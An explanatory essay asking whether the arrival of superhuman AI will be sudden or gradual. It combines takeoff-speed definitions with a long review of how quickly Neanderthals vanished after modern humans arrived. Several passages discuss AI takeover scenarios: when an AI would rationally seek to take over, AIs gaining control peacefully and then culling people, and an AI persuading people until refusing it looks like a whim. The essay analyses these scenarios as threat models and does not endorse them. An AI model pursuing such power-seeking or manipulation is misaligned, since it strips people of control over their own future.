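# Will the transition to superhuman AI be sudden or gradual? The evidence from the Neanderthals, technology and AI itself

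## What counts as a sudden transition, and what as a gradual one?

Humans are the most capable agents on Earth, and the fate of most other species now depends on what people do. For several decades, some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that machines will one day take over this position. Such machines would be *superhuman AI*, meaning artificial intelligence that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. If superhuman AI comes, people could lose their position within weeks, or so slowly that nobody could later name the year it happened.

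The name for that outcome, the *end of the human era*, goes back to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The phrase refers to the point after which humans are no longer the most capable agents and no longer decide what happens. It does not necessarily mean extinction, which Vinge listed as one of several possibilities. He illustrated the others with the various ways people treat animals.

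Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. His thirty years ran out in 2023 with no such machine in existence, though the range has a few years left. The statistician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes, had earlier thought it more probable than not that an "ultraintelligent machine" would appear within the twentieth century, and none did. These missed dates suggest that the forecasters misjudged the timing, but they are poor evidence on how abrupt the change would be once it began.

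Vinge's paper is harder to classify as sudden or gradual than its abstract is. He based his forecast largely on computer hardware, which had improved along a steady curve for decades, and he expected machines to take over higher and higher kinds of job gradually, over a long run-up. But he expected the arrival itself to go faster than any earlier technical revolution, and wondered what the world would look like a month or two, or even a day or two, later. He also thought the trigger would probably come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers involved. A steady curve, a very fast change and a surprise are compatible because they concern different things: whether progress jumps, how fast it goes, and how long people have between a clear warning and the loss of control.

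### Jumps and rates

A jump, or *discontinuity*, is a rise in some measure of progress well above its earlier trend. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across the board), AI Impacts measures such a jump by how many years of progress at the old rate it equals. The ratings of chess programs, for instance, jumped by a little over five years' worth of progress in 2007. *Discontinuous progress investigation*, also by AI Impacts, gives a made-up example. A measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. That 200-unit rise would have taken a hundred years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

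A quantity that doubles every four months never jumps, because each reading follows the trend of the earlier ones. It doubles three times a year, so it grows 8-fold in one year, 64-fold in two and 512-fold in three. The measure with the 95-year jump, meanwhile, has grown by a third.

Classifying a transition as sudden or gradual takes some judgment, as AI Impacts acknowledges. If an analyst fits a straight line to the first few measurements of a quantity that keeps doubling, every later measurement will appear to jump above the trend.

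People also disagree about what has to change suddenly. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an online essay, also counts a sudden step in the *rate* of progress as a discontinuity, and reserves "continuous, but fast" for growth that follows a single steepening curve. The two definitions can give different answers for AI that helps to build better AI. AI Impacts does not strictly count such a feedback loop as a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, though it grants that the loop could look much like one to the people living through it. Under the essay's definition, the loop would be a discontinuity if machines went abruptly from no ability to improve themselves to a great deal, but not if the ability grew from small beginnings.

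Another essay, *Continuous takeoff is a bad name*, argues that "continuous" and "discontinuous" are the wrong words for this debate. It depicts both sudden leaps and steady gains in AI as series of discrete steps, but these are only examples. Progress could also be continuous and still prove right the people who expect a sharp break, or discontinuous and prove their opponents right. In the essay's view, the two sides really disagree about how closely future progress will resemble past progress. This is a fair complaint about the word. Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress mostly answers it, because only a step's size relative to past progress then matters.

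### How long a takeoff lasts

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but didn't rule out a slow one.

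Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, define the same words differently. They call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades. Bostrom would call takeoffs of six months and two years both moderate, but they would call the first fast and the second slow. They also allow a different endpoint, when AI does almost all economically productive work, which could come well after AI becomes capable of doing it.

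The starting line is no clearer, since machines pass people at different tasks in different years. Kokotajlo, in a note for AI Impacts, remarks that the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, got round the difficulty in February 2018 by timing the world economy instead of the machines. In his test a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one.)

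World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. That is growth of nearly 3 percent a year, whereas doubling in four years takes about 19 percent. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore include years of growth at more than six times the present rate.

Kokotajlo applied Christiano's test to estimates of gross world product since prehistory, to see whether output had ever doubled in some period without having doubled earlier in a period up to four times as long. He found two apparent cases, neither of which was the Industrial Revolution. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled within four thousand years. It probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though the records for that period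 are sparse. If these estimates are roughly right, a takeoff that failed Christiano's test would be more abrupt, relative to what came before it, than any economic change of the past five thousand years.

Even a technology that advances smoothly could fail this test. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI advances gradually but is too small a share of output to noticeably affect the total until just before it becomes transformative. Suppose AI produces 0.1 of an economy's 100 units of output, and its output doubles every four months while the rest of the economy stays constant.

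| Years from the start | Output from AI | Total output | Growth over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100.0 | |
| 1 | 0.8 | 100.7 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 6.4 | 106.3 | 5.6% |
| 3 | 51.2 | 151.1 | 42% |
| 4 | 409.6 | 509.5 | 237% |

About two and a half years in, total output is only a sixth above its starting level. It then doubles over the next twelve months, without first having doubled over a four-year period. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, even though the curve for AI is smooth throughout.

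### What people measure, and by which clock

Output can also lag behind ability because deployment is delayed. A car that drives itself well adds nothing to the economy while regulators keep it off the road. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted under the researchers' direction, trace part of the disagreement among forecasters to this sort of gap. Some forecasters predict when a technical capability will arrive, others when it will be deployed, and others when it will transform society. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

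Sixty-nine years is a long time for employers to keep paying people whom machines outperform at everything, and some of the gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. But Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing accounts for ten to fifteen years, which would leave more than fifty. People who expect the same future may therefore date the transition differently, depending on whether they go by what machines can do or by when jobs are automated.

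Control over events also differs, because it depends on thresholds, such as whether people could still switch off a system that resisted. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* illustrates how ability relates to its effects with a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The rate of progress is the same throughout, but the year it goes from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a third-tier journal, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 changes everything in society.

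Whether a transition counts as sudden also depends on the timescale. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that the Industrial Revolution looks sudden on a scale of millennia, yet the people who lived through it saw decades of separate inventions and no single moment of industrialisation. A three-year transition would last about a tenth of a human generation. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* reports an older forecast of roughly three years between AI that can do 20 percent of jobs and AI that can do all of them. It compares such a takeoff to Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but also very steep. Three years may give a legislature only enough time to pass one law. If that law takes two years to draft, pass and bring into force, a quantity that doubles every four months will be 64 times larger when the law takes effect than when drafting began.

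### Warning time

For anyone who hopes to intervene, the time left after a clear warning matters more than the shape of the curve. That time depends on how early the warning comes as well as on the growth rate. Suppose people lose control when a quantity that doubles every four months reaches some critical level. If they become alarmed when it is at an eighth of that level, they have one year left. To have three years, they must become alarmed when it is at 1/512 of that level, when there may be very little to see. If the quantity doubled every five years instead, a warning at an eighth of the critical level would leave them fifteen years.

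*More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* distinguishes how long progress takes from how steep it is and whether it jumps. It divides the problem into whether people will see advanced AI coming and whether they will then have time to react. On these two points, gradual progress is not necessarily safer than sudden progress. A jump might alert people, though possibly too late to be of use. Smooth, slow progress over a long period might let people get used to each change, so that they fail to notice the danger until it is too late.

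Still, Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect that in a slow takeoff, safety researchers would have a much better idea of what kind of system they had to make safe, and that public concern could lead to perhaps hundreds of times as much work on the problem as had been done before. Both benefits of the extra time depend on people recognising the takeoff while it is under way.

### The main camps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, expects a sudden transition to vastly superhuman AI, taking between a few hours and a few years depending on where one starts counting. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated him in 2008, expected a gradual transition over decades or centuries, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Christiano also expects a continuous transition, but a much faster one than Hanson did, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* reports that he gives a fast takeoff about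 a one-in-three chance. He and Yudkowsky agree that progress would be very fast once AI had reached human level, but disagree about how much the world will already have changed by then.

Sceptics expect no such transition. Vinge named two, the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, and described what would happen if they were right. Computers would become very powerful and then stop improving, and no machine would ever "wake up". He thought people would probably look back on this time as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

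## What is the comparison with the Neanderthals meant to show?

The Neanderthals were a different kind of human from people today. They lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years, controlled fire, made sophisticated tools and hunted large animals. They disappeared some thousands of years after modern humans spread into their territory. Some people who expect superhuman AI treat this as a precedent in which one intelligent population displaced another, and think AI may do the same to people.

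### Who makes the comparison

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who works on AI, made the comparison in October 2025 while explaining why he and others wanted a ban on superintelligence until experts agree that it can be built safely. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), he told the interviewer that people dominate the Earth because they are smart, not because they are strong. Modern humans were smarter than the Neanderthals, he said, and "that's why things didn't go so well for them". He spent one sentence on the Neanderthals, after mentioning tigers in a zoo and before paraphrasing Alan Turing. According to Tegmark, Turing said in 1951 that if people ever built a new species of superintelligent robots, the robots would by default end up in charge.

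The historian Yuval Noah Harari used the Neanderthals differently, as a measure of how much humans might change, in a 2017 Carnegie Council talk on his book *Homo Deus*. He thought *Homo sapiens* would very likely disappear within a century or two, because people would upgrade themselves into something more different from us than we are from Neanderthals. He contrasted this with films in which robots kill everyone, and the Neanderthals' extinction played no part in his argument. In The Wall Street Journal's *'Sapiens' Author Yuval Noah Harari on the Promise and Peril of AI* (June 2025), he did call AI the first "real competition" people have had on the planet, but he compared it to a wave of immigrants who arrive at the speed of light and did not mention the Neanderthals.

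The fuller versions of the comparison are mostly in essays, newspaper columns and online comments. Pinheiro (2026), in *We Are the Neanderthals*, starts from the meeting of Neanderthals and modern humans in Eurasia about 45,000 years ago and predicts a "quiet replacement" of human intelligence. A Chilean opinion column with the same title, El Mostrador's *Somos los neandertales* (2026), is about who will really be in charge once machines think better than people. The closest thing to a worked-out debate took place in the comments of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people discuss risks from AI.

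### The argument in steps

Pieced together from these versions, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. For a very long time, the Neanderthals had no superior where they lived.
2. A more capable population arrived.
3. The Neanderthals disappeared, because the newcomers were more capable.
4. Superhuman AI would stand to people as modern humans stood to the Neanderthals, in whatever respects decided the outcome.
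5. So if people build superhuman AI, they should expect to lose their place as well.

Archaeologists agree that the Neanderthals disappeared, but they disagree about the cause given in step 3. Step 4 depends on that cause. If the newcomers won because they were cleverer, AI might well have the same advantage. If they won because they were more numerous or carried diseases, step 4 needs an explanation of what the equivalent would be for AI. Step 5 predicts only the end of the human era, which people could survive, although the Neanderthals did not survive the end of theirs.

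The five steps also contain no durations. People use the comparison to support three independent claims. The first, about outcome, is that the less capable population disappears. Testing it requires many cases in which unequal populations met, including those in which the weaker one survived, and some knowledge of the causes. The second, about pace, is that the end comes abruptly after a very long stable period. This can be tested with dates. The third, about perception, is that those who are losing their place do not recognise it in time. Testing this would require knowing what the Neanderthals believed, and they left no record of it. Only the claim about pace bears directly on whether the transition to superhuman AI will be sudden or gradual.

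### Does the more capable side win by default?

The forum debate was about outcome. It began in July 2024 under an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, in which he asked when it would be rational for an AI to try to take over the world. Carlsmith (2024) thought this would depend on how the AI's best takeover plan compared with its best peaceful plan, given the chance of success, how bad failure would be and any aversion the AI had to the steps along the way. In his view, the classic arguments for AI risk mostly skip this comparison because they assume an AI so powerful that it could take over very easily and by many routes.

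Matthew Barnett commented that violent takeover seemed a worse option for an AI than trade. An AI that wanted an enormous number of paperclips (a stock example of a pointless goal) could sell its labour and buy them. If it went to war, it would have to pay for the fighting, and it might lose. Everyone whose plans it threatened, including other AIs, would have a reason to resist. Barnett also thought that any wars of conquest would more likely be between mixed coalitions of AIs and humans than between all AIs and all humans.

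Erich Grunewald replied that the same was true of modern humans and Neanderthals. Violence was dangerous for modern humans too. The Neanderthals had a strong motive to fight back, and peaceful trade might have spared both sides the risk. No single person led the modern humans, who probably often fought each other. The Neanderthals went extinct anyway, and Grunewald thought this was largely because of what modern humans did. He called the analogy imperfect and inconclusive, and only one of several reasons for worry. But he saw further parallels in that AIs might compete with people for land and energy, and that their population might be larger and grow faster.

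In his answer, Barnett accepted that when two populations live alongside each other, the less intelligent one *sometimes* dies out through competition and violence, though he thought the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent was rather weak. He had meant to attack the claim that the more intelligent population *by default* develops goals that lead to the other's extinction, unless the two share values. He thought many people on the forum believed this.

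Barnett is right about the logic. A single extinction proves that such a thing can happen, so Grunewald's example refutes the view that costly violence and divided leadership guarantee the weaker side's survival, though it doesn't show how often the weaker side dies out. But Barnett's second claim is about goals, which Grunewald's parallels don't require. A population that grows faster and uses the same land can crowd out its neighbours even if none of its members wants them gone.

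The two also disagreed more about extinction than about who would end up in charge. Barnett said he tended to imagine a transition from sentient biological life to sentient artificial life, and he did not think it would be very bad if AIs lawfully acquired almost all the world's wealth. That would very probably end the human era without a war. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who took part in the same discussion, was less comfortable. He described AIs that gain control peacefully, conclude that people use too many resources, and then use legitimate means to reduce people's rights and cull their numbers until a small population is left in something like a nature reserve.

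### The revived Neanderthals

A thought experiment from another discussion on the forum reverses the comparison. Suppose scientists bring the Neanderthals back, engineer them to be smarter and stronger than modern humans, and integrate them into society. Their numbers grow until everyone can see that they would win if they united against the rest of humanity. The commenter who proposed this doubted that humanity would be likely to go extinct, at least in the near to medium term, because the Neanderthals could kill everyone but probably wouldn't want to, even if their values differed substantially from ours. The commenter thought that anyone who predicted extinction, whether from these Neanderthals or from AI, should explain specifically how it would happen.

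The example separates ability from motive, as intended. But it persuades largely because of the word "integrated", which will lead readers to picture Neanderthals who grew up among people, have jobs and friends, and need the same food and air as everyone else. Such Neanderthals would have many reasons to leave their neighbours alive, and the two sides disagree about whether an AI would have similar reasons. One commenter conceded that extinction was unlikely but still thought a takeover reasonably likely. The same commenter was fairly relaxed about being ruled by Neanderthals, which suggests that it matters a good deal who the successors are.

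### Gorillas and a second species

Two other arguments are easy to confuse with this one. The first is the "gorilla problem", which the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now survive only as far as human decisions allow. Russell asked whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than themselves. Gorillas still exist, so this argument is about losing control to something far more capable. The second argument is that a small advantage may be enough. Neanderthals were close relatives of the people who replaced them, and if a small advantage was enough to displace them, AI might not need to be very far ahead of people to do the same.

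Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has raised the problem of control without using gorillas or Neanderthals as examples. In an interview excerpted in the newsletter *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, he asked how many examples there are of a much less smart thing controlling a much smarter one, and the interviewer, Alex Kantrowitz, answered "Zero". Fortune (2026) reports that Hinton proposes giving AI "maternal instincts", so that it would want to protect people even though they could not control it.

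According to the "second species" argument, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo named in 2020, people control the world because of their intelligence. If they build AIs that are much more intelligent and that pursue large-scale goals in conflict with human ones, the AIs will gain control and humanity will be only the second most powerful species. This argument doesn't need a precedent, so it would be just as strong if archaeologists proved that a disease had killed every Neanderthal. Tegmark uses both arguments in the same interview, since he also wants people to think of superintelligence as "a new robot species".

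A "new species" can also mean machines that some people still control. Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, wrote in September 2026 of "a new artificial species" in a post quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. He was describing what would follow if the AI companies succeeded in controlling their systems. The new species would obey a handful of people, and everyone else would have lost their say.

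### Would people notice?

The claim about perception draws heavily on William Golding's novel *The Inheritors* (1955), which follows a small band of Neanderthals as they meet modern humans for the first time. Golding tells almost the whole story from the Neanderthals' point of view. In an April 2026 essay on glia.ca, also titled *The Inheritors*, Jhave reads the novel as a parable about AI. In one scene, a twig suddenly appears in a dead tree beside the face of a Neanderthal called Lok. It smells of goose and of berries he knows he must not eat. The reader works out that someone has just tried to kill him, but Lok does not. Jhave also quotes a review by Alex Altair, who thinks losing the future to AI would be at least as confusing. Altair doubts that people would fight valiantly to the end, because "that requires knowing there is a fight".

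Tegmark makes the same point with a rhinoceros, which could not understand how small creatures on two legs were driving its kind to extinction. (He called it the North American black rhino, but black rhinos are African. He presumably meant the western subspecies, which conservationists declared extinct in 2011.)

In Golding's novel, the Neanderthals fail to understand what is happening because the newcomers' technology is beyond them. This is a modern human's fiction, and nobody knows what real Neanderthals made of the newcomers. They may also have missed their displacement because it was slow. If it took 4,000 years and a generation lasted 25, it stretched over 160 generations, and few individuals would have seen much change in their lifetime.

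People today differ from the Neanderthals in at least one way, because they have been writing about superhuman AI for decades before its arrival. The columnist in El Mostrador stresses that the Neanderthals did not know, in the column's phrase, that the world was changing owner, while people today still can. But the columnist doubts that a general warning will be enough. People may go on clicking "authorise" several times a day without reading the small print, and believe that whoever presses the button is in charge. A superior intelligence would not have to force anyone. It could support its suggestions with better arguments than any objection, until refusing them looked like a whim.

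### What the comparison implies about pace

The writers who discuss how fast the Neanderthals disappeared mostly treat it as slow. Pinheiro describes a quiet replacement, and Grunewald brought up the Neanderthals partly to show that a takeover need not be a single violent event. The El Mostrador columnist thinks the Neanderthals had an advantage over us because they had thousands of years, whereas some of the people who build AI think the change could come within three or four years, or perhaps a decade. But the columnist also says the Neanderthals never knew what was happening, so it is hard to see how the extra time helped them.

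The Neanderthals' disappearance looks abrupt only compared with how long they had existed. If they lasted 300,000 years and disappeared over 5,000, their decline took up less than 2 percent of their history. Modern humans have also existed for roughly 300,000 years, so a decline of the same proportion would take about 5,000 years. For it to take four years, AI would have to displace people more than a thousand times faster than modern humans displaced the Neanderthals. That may happen, but any evidence for it has to come from AI.

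In some forecasts, the transition takes far less than four years. *Things usually end slowly*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Yudkowsky's picture of a world economy that grows at 5 percent a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". It compares such claims with base rates, meaning how long similar endings have usually taken, though its author calls the sketch very rough and would like someone to do it more carefully. The Neanderthals would be one case in that comparison. To include them, archaeologists need to know when modern humans reached each region and when the last Neanderthals there died.

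## How quickly did the Neanderthals disappear?

The last Neanderthals probably died about 40,000 years ago, several thousand years after modern humans arrived in Europe. Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals?* gives the overlap as at least 2,600 years and perhaps as long as 7,000. It dates the Neanderthals' origin to about 400,000 years ago, but any such date is approximate because they evolved gradually. Human remains from Sima de los Huesos in Spain are about 430,000 years old, and *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) notes that their nuclear DNA already resembles that of early Neanderthals.

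An error of 30,000 years in the date of origin would hardly matter here, but an error of just 3,000 years in the overlap could more than double the shortest of these estimates or mean there was no overlap.

### Why the dates are uncertain

Most of the dates come from radiocarbon dating. Living things take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. After they die, half of what remains decays every 5,568 years, according to the University of Oxford's *Neanderthals and modern humans ‘overlapped’ in Europe for up to 5,400 years* (2014). About 0.7 percent is left after 40,000 years and about 0.2 percent after 50,000 years, which is roughly the limit of the method.

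So little carbon-14 is left in bones this old that a trace of modern carbon can badly distort the date. If modern carbon makes up 1 percent of the carbon in a 40,000-year-old bone, the bone will appear to be about 33,000 years old. That error of about 7,000 years is as long as the longest overlap in Live Science's range. Modern carbon always makes bones look younger, so contaminated bones make the Neanderthals seem to have survived later than they did.

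This probably happened at Goyet, a cave in Belgium, where one Neanderthal bone was dated to 37,000 to 36,000 years ago. Fotiadou and colleagues think varnish contaminated the bone. They found that its mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers, was identical to that of another Neanderthal from the cave, who lived 43,000 to 42,000 years ago. Laboratories now reduce contamination by filtering the collagen they extract from bone.

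The amount of carbon-14 in the atmosphere has also varied, so researchers need a calibration curve to convert radiocarbon ages into calendar years. *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap* (Djakovic, Key and Soressi, 2022) reports that, according to the latest curve, the radiocarbon clock ran almost twice as fast as it should have between 48,000 and 40,000 years ago. A thousand calendar years can therefore look like nearly two thousand. For this reason, some researchers suggest that modern humans replaced the Neanderthals over a shorter period, and slightly earlier, than they used to think.

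Even an accurate date may be assigned to the wrong kind of human. Human bones are rare, so archaeologists often date layers of stone tools and infer who made them. They attribute Mousterian tools to Neanderthals and Protoaurignacian tools to modern humans. The second attribution rests on two milk teeth from Italian caves, the only human remains that Djakovic and colleagues could cite from Protoaurignacian layers. When a major set of new dates came out, Wil Roebroeks, an archaeologist at Leiden University, called the dating impressive but pointed out that nobody had conclusively linked the tools to particular kinds of human (Associated Press, *Neanderthals and humans had 'ample time' to mix*, 2014).

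### When modern humans arrived

Bones that contain DNA avoid the problem with tools. The best early examples come from a cave at Ranis in Germany, where the bones have been radiocarbon dated to between 49,540 and 42,200 years ago. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, 2024) describes DNA from six modern humans found there, including a mother and her young daughter. Two of the six were fifth- or sixth-degree relatives of a woman whose skull was found at Zlatý kůň, about 230 kilometres away in Czechia. Their population numbered only a few hundred and has no descendants today.

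Modern humans also reached Bacho Kiro in Bulgaria around this time. Djakovic and colleagues describe a first, possibly unsuccessful migration into Europe between about 47,000 and 44,000 years ago. A second began around 42,000 years ago, and this one lasted.

Modern humans may have reached Grotte Mandrin, a cave in the Rhône valley, much earlier. Excavators there found a single milk tooth that they attribute to a modern human, in a layer that *The three waves*, a paper on the earliest modern human cultures in the region, dates to between 56,800 and 51,700 years ago. Djakovic and colleagues want more evidence before they accept such an early arrival. Even if the attribution is right, these people didn't stay. According to *Buca della Iena and Grotta del Capriolo* (Gennai, Higham and colleagues, 2025), Neanderthals returned to the cave and used it until about 42,000 years ago.

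The length of the overlap therefore depends on which arrival we count from, much as the length of an AI takeoff depends on when we say it began. If the Neanderthals were gone 40,000 years ago, they survived for about 14,000 years after modern humans reached Mandrin, about 7,000 after the first well-supported migration and about 2,000 after the lasting one.

### How long the two populations overlapped

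Roebroeks was commenting on dates from Higham and colleagues (2014), *The timing and spatiotemporal patterning of Neanderthal disappearance*. They obtained about 200 new radiocarbon dates from 40 sites between Russia and Spain. Their statistical model, which assigns probabilities to possible dates, combined these with the order of the layers in the ground, since a lower layer is normally older than the one above it. They found a 95.4 percent probability that the Mousterian had ended across Europe by some point between 41,030 and 39,260 years ago. By comparing this with the earliest sites they attributed to modern humans, they estimated an overlap of 2,600 to 5,400 years.

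Those earliest sites contain Uluzzian tools, a type found in Italy and southern Greece. The link between these tools and modern humans relied on teeth from one Italian cave, Grotta del Cavallo. *Analysis of Site Formation and Assemblage Integrity* argues that the context of these finds is too weak to show who made the tools. It attributes the Uluzzian to Neanderthals, on the grounds that no modern human remains in Europe were reliably dated to more than about 41,400 years ago. The bones from Ranis have since disproved this, but they don't show who made the Uluzzian tools. They also make that question less important, because Sümer and colleagues find an overlap of at least 5,000 years in Europe without relying on the Uluzzian.

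Djakovic and colleagues studied a smaller area, France and northern Spain. Nobody is likely to find the very first or last member of a population, so they used optimal linear estimation to infer the missing time at each end from the spacing of the known finds. When the latest finds are close together in time, the population probably disappeared soon after the last one, but wide gaps mean it may have survived much longer.

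Estimates from 66 radiocarbon dates place the arrival of modern humans between 42,653 and 42,269 years ago. Neanderthal bones place the last Neanderthal deaths between 40,870 and 40,457 years ago, which gives an overlap of 1,400 to 2,200 years. Including the Châtelperronian, a tool industry that most archaeologists attribute to Neanderthals and that lasted until about 39,800 years ago, extends the overlap to as much as 2,900 years.

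These ranges look more precise than they are, because they mostly reflect the difference between two ways of handling the dates. The model gives a 5 percent chance that the arrival was earlier than 44,172 years ago, and a 5 percent chance that the Châtelperronian ended later than 37,572 years ago. If both of these outer limits were right, the overlap would be 6,600 years.

Some Neanderthals may have survived later in Spain. According to Live Science, small groups were living in the south about 37,000 years ago, and Neanderthals were effectively extinct by 34,000 years ago. But Higham and colleagues could not confirm the late dates from Gorham's Cave in Gibraltar, once a leading candidate for the last refuge. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (Shao, Klein and colleagues, 2025) counts about 100 Neanderthal-era sites in Spain and Portugal. Only a dozen are likely to be younger than 42,000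 years, and those dates still need checking. Neanderthals had probably abandoned the rest before 45,000 years ago. The safer date for their extinction is therefore about 40,000 years ago, but if a few survived later, they overlapped with modern humans for thousands of years longer.

### What DNA adds

Genetics provides a second source of dates, because modern humans and Neanderthals had children together. Their early descendants inherited long stretches of Neanderthal DNA. These stretches break into shorter pieces as each generation reshuffles its chromosomes, so their length shows roughly how many generations have passed since the interbreeding.

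Sümer and colleagues estimate that the people at Ranis lived 56 to 98 generations after the interbreeding, or about 1,600 to 2,800 years at 29 years per generation. The best-preserved individual lived between 46,580 and 43,400 years ago, so the interbreeding took place about 49,000 to 45,000 years ago. Everyone outside Africa today has Neanderthal DNA from the same episode. Iasi and colleagues, also writing in 2024, date most of the interbreeding to between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago. Shao and colleagues cite both ranges.

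Earlier estimates were much less precise. *An Extended Admixture Pulse Model Reveals the Limitations to Human–Neandertal Introgression Dating* lists one of 86,000 to 37,000 years ago, later narrowed to 54,000 to 41,000 years ago. The Ranis estimate is more precise because the people studied lived so soon after the interbreeding.

If the last Neanderthals died 40,000 years ago, Neanderthals survived for 5,000 to 9,000 years after this interbreeding. This supports a long overlap without assuming who made which tools, although it still relies on radiocarbon to date the bones. It is weaker evidence for Europe, because the interbreeding probably took place in southwestern Asia, according to *Initial Upper Palaeolithic humans in Europe had recent Neanderthal ancestry*.

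Modern humans and Neanderthals also met in Europe. A modern human who lived in Romania about 40,000 years ago had a Neanderthal ancestor fewer than ten generations back, or within about 300 years. But the evidence for such recent interbreeding comes only from modern humans. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* reports that none of ten Neanderthals who lived between 49,800 and 40,000 years ago had recent modern human ancestry. One explanation, which Djakovic and colleagues suggest for some regions, is that the first modern humans there never met any Neanderthals.

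DNA also shows how the Neanderthals' numbers changed. Fotiadou and colleagues compared ten new mitochondrial genomes with 49 published ones. Of the 22 available from late Neanderthals, 20 belong to a single branch, which began to diversify about 65,000 years ago (likely range 76,000 to 56,000). Archaeological sites from that time are most concentrated in southern France. The researchers infer that Neanderthals retreated during a very cold period, perhaps to south-western France, and that the survivors' descendants spread back across Europe and replaced most of the older maternal lines.

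Live Science describes two earlier times when the Neanderthals nearly went extinct, about 135,000 and 100,000 years ago, and recovered. Their end therefore did not follow hundreds of thousands of stable years, contrary to what the claim about pace in the comparison with AI assumes.

The Neanderthals' effective population size began its last decline about 44,500 years ago and reached its lowest point about 42,000 years ago, according to Fotiadou and colleagues. Effective population size is roughly the number of breeding individuals needed to account for the observed genetic diversity, and is usually well below the number of people alive. The timing is approximate because the estimate covers only maternal lines. Taken at face value, these dates mean the steep part of the decline lasted 2,500 years, or about 100 generations. That is shorter than most estimates of the Neanderthals' overlap with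 modern humans, since two populations can share a continent for a long time before either one shrinks.

### One valley and a whole continent

The figures for Europe combine regions with very different histories. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* (Vidal-Cordasco, Terlato and colleagues, 2023) divided the continent into 16 regions and estimated when Neanderthal tools disappeared and modern human tools appeared in each. On the lower Danube, the two overlapped for at least 4,800 years. In a quarter of the regions, including Britain and the Carpathians, Neanderthal tools disappeared before modern human tools appeared. In the southern Balkans the gap was more than 5,000 years, so the land may have been uninhabited when modern humans arrived.

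Some of these local figures depend heavily on which dates are included. In the Rhône basin, the central estimates give an overlap of about 9,500 years with the broader set of dates, but only about 2,400 years with dates from objects that people had clearly handled, such as butchered bones or charcoal from hearths. The order of events in the Danube and Carpathian regions is the same with either set.

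In Cantabria, on Spain's northern coast, Neanderthals seem to have disappeared more than once. *Chronological reassessment of the Middle to Upper Paleolithic transition* dates the end of the Mousterian there to between 47,900 and 45,100 years ago, and the start of the Châtelperronian to about 42,600. *The intrusive nature of the Châtelperronian in the Iberian Peninsula* also finds a gap between the two in northern Spain and interprets it as the extinction of the local Neanderthals, followed by the arrival of others from southern France. The first disappearance may have had no direct connection with modern humans.

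Modern humans could replace Neanderthals at a single site quickly. At Mandrin, *The three waves* puts at most one year between the last Neanderthal stay and the arrival of modern humans, although it doesn't show that they drove the Neanderthals out. Elsewhere, the replacement may have taken only a few generations in a given valley, but radiocarbon dating is rarely precise enough to show it. The calibrated date for the Neanderthal from Saint-Césaire in France spans more than 2,200 years, or about 90 generations. *Back to the future*, which tests a more precise form of radiocarbon dating at Bacho Kiro, warns that one common method for heavily contaminated bones is too imprecise to settle how the Neanderthals disappeared. Where a layer of modern human tools lies directly above a layer of Neanderthal ones, the replacement could have taken ten years or a thousand.

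### Two clocks

The table measures several overlaps against the Neanderthals' 400,000 years of existence and against a generation of 25 years.

| Overlap | Years | Share of 400,000 years | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and northern Spain, shortest estimate (Djakovic and colleagues) | 1,400 | 0.35% | 56 |
| Europe, low estimate (Higham and colleagues) | 2,600 | 0.65% | 104 |
| Europe, high estimate (Higham and colleagues) | 5,400 | 1.35% | 216 |
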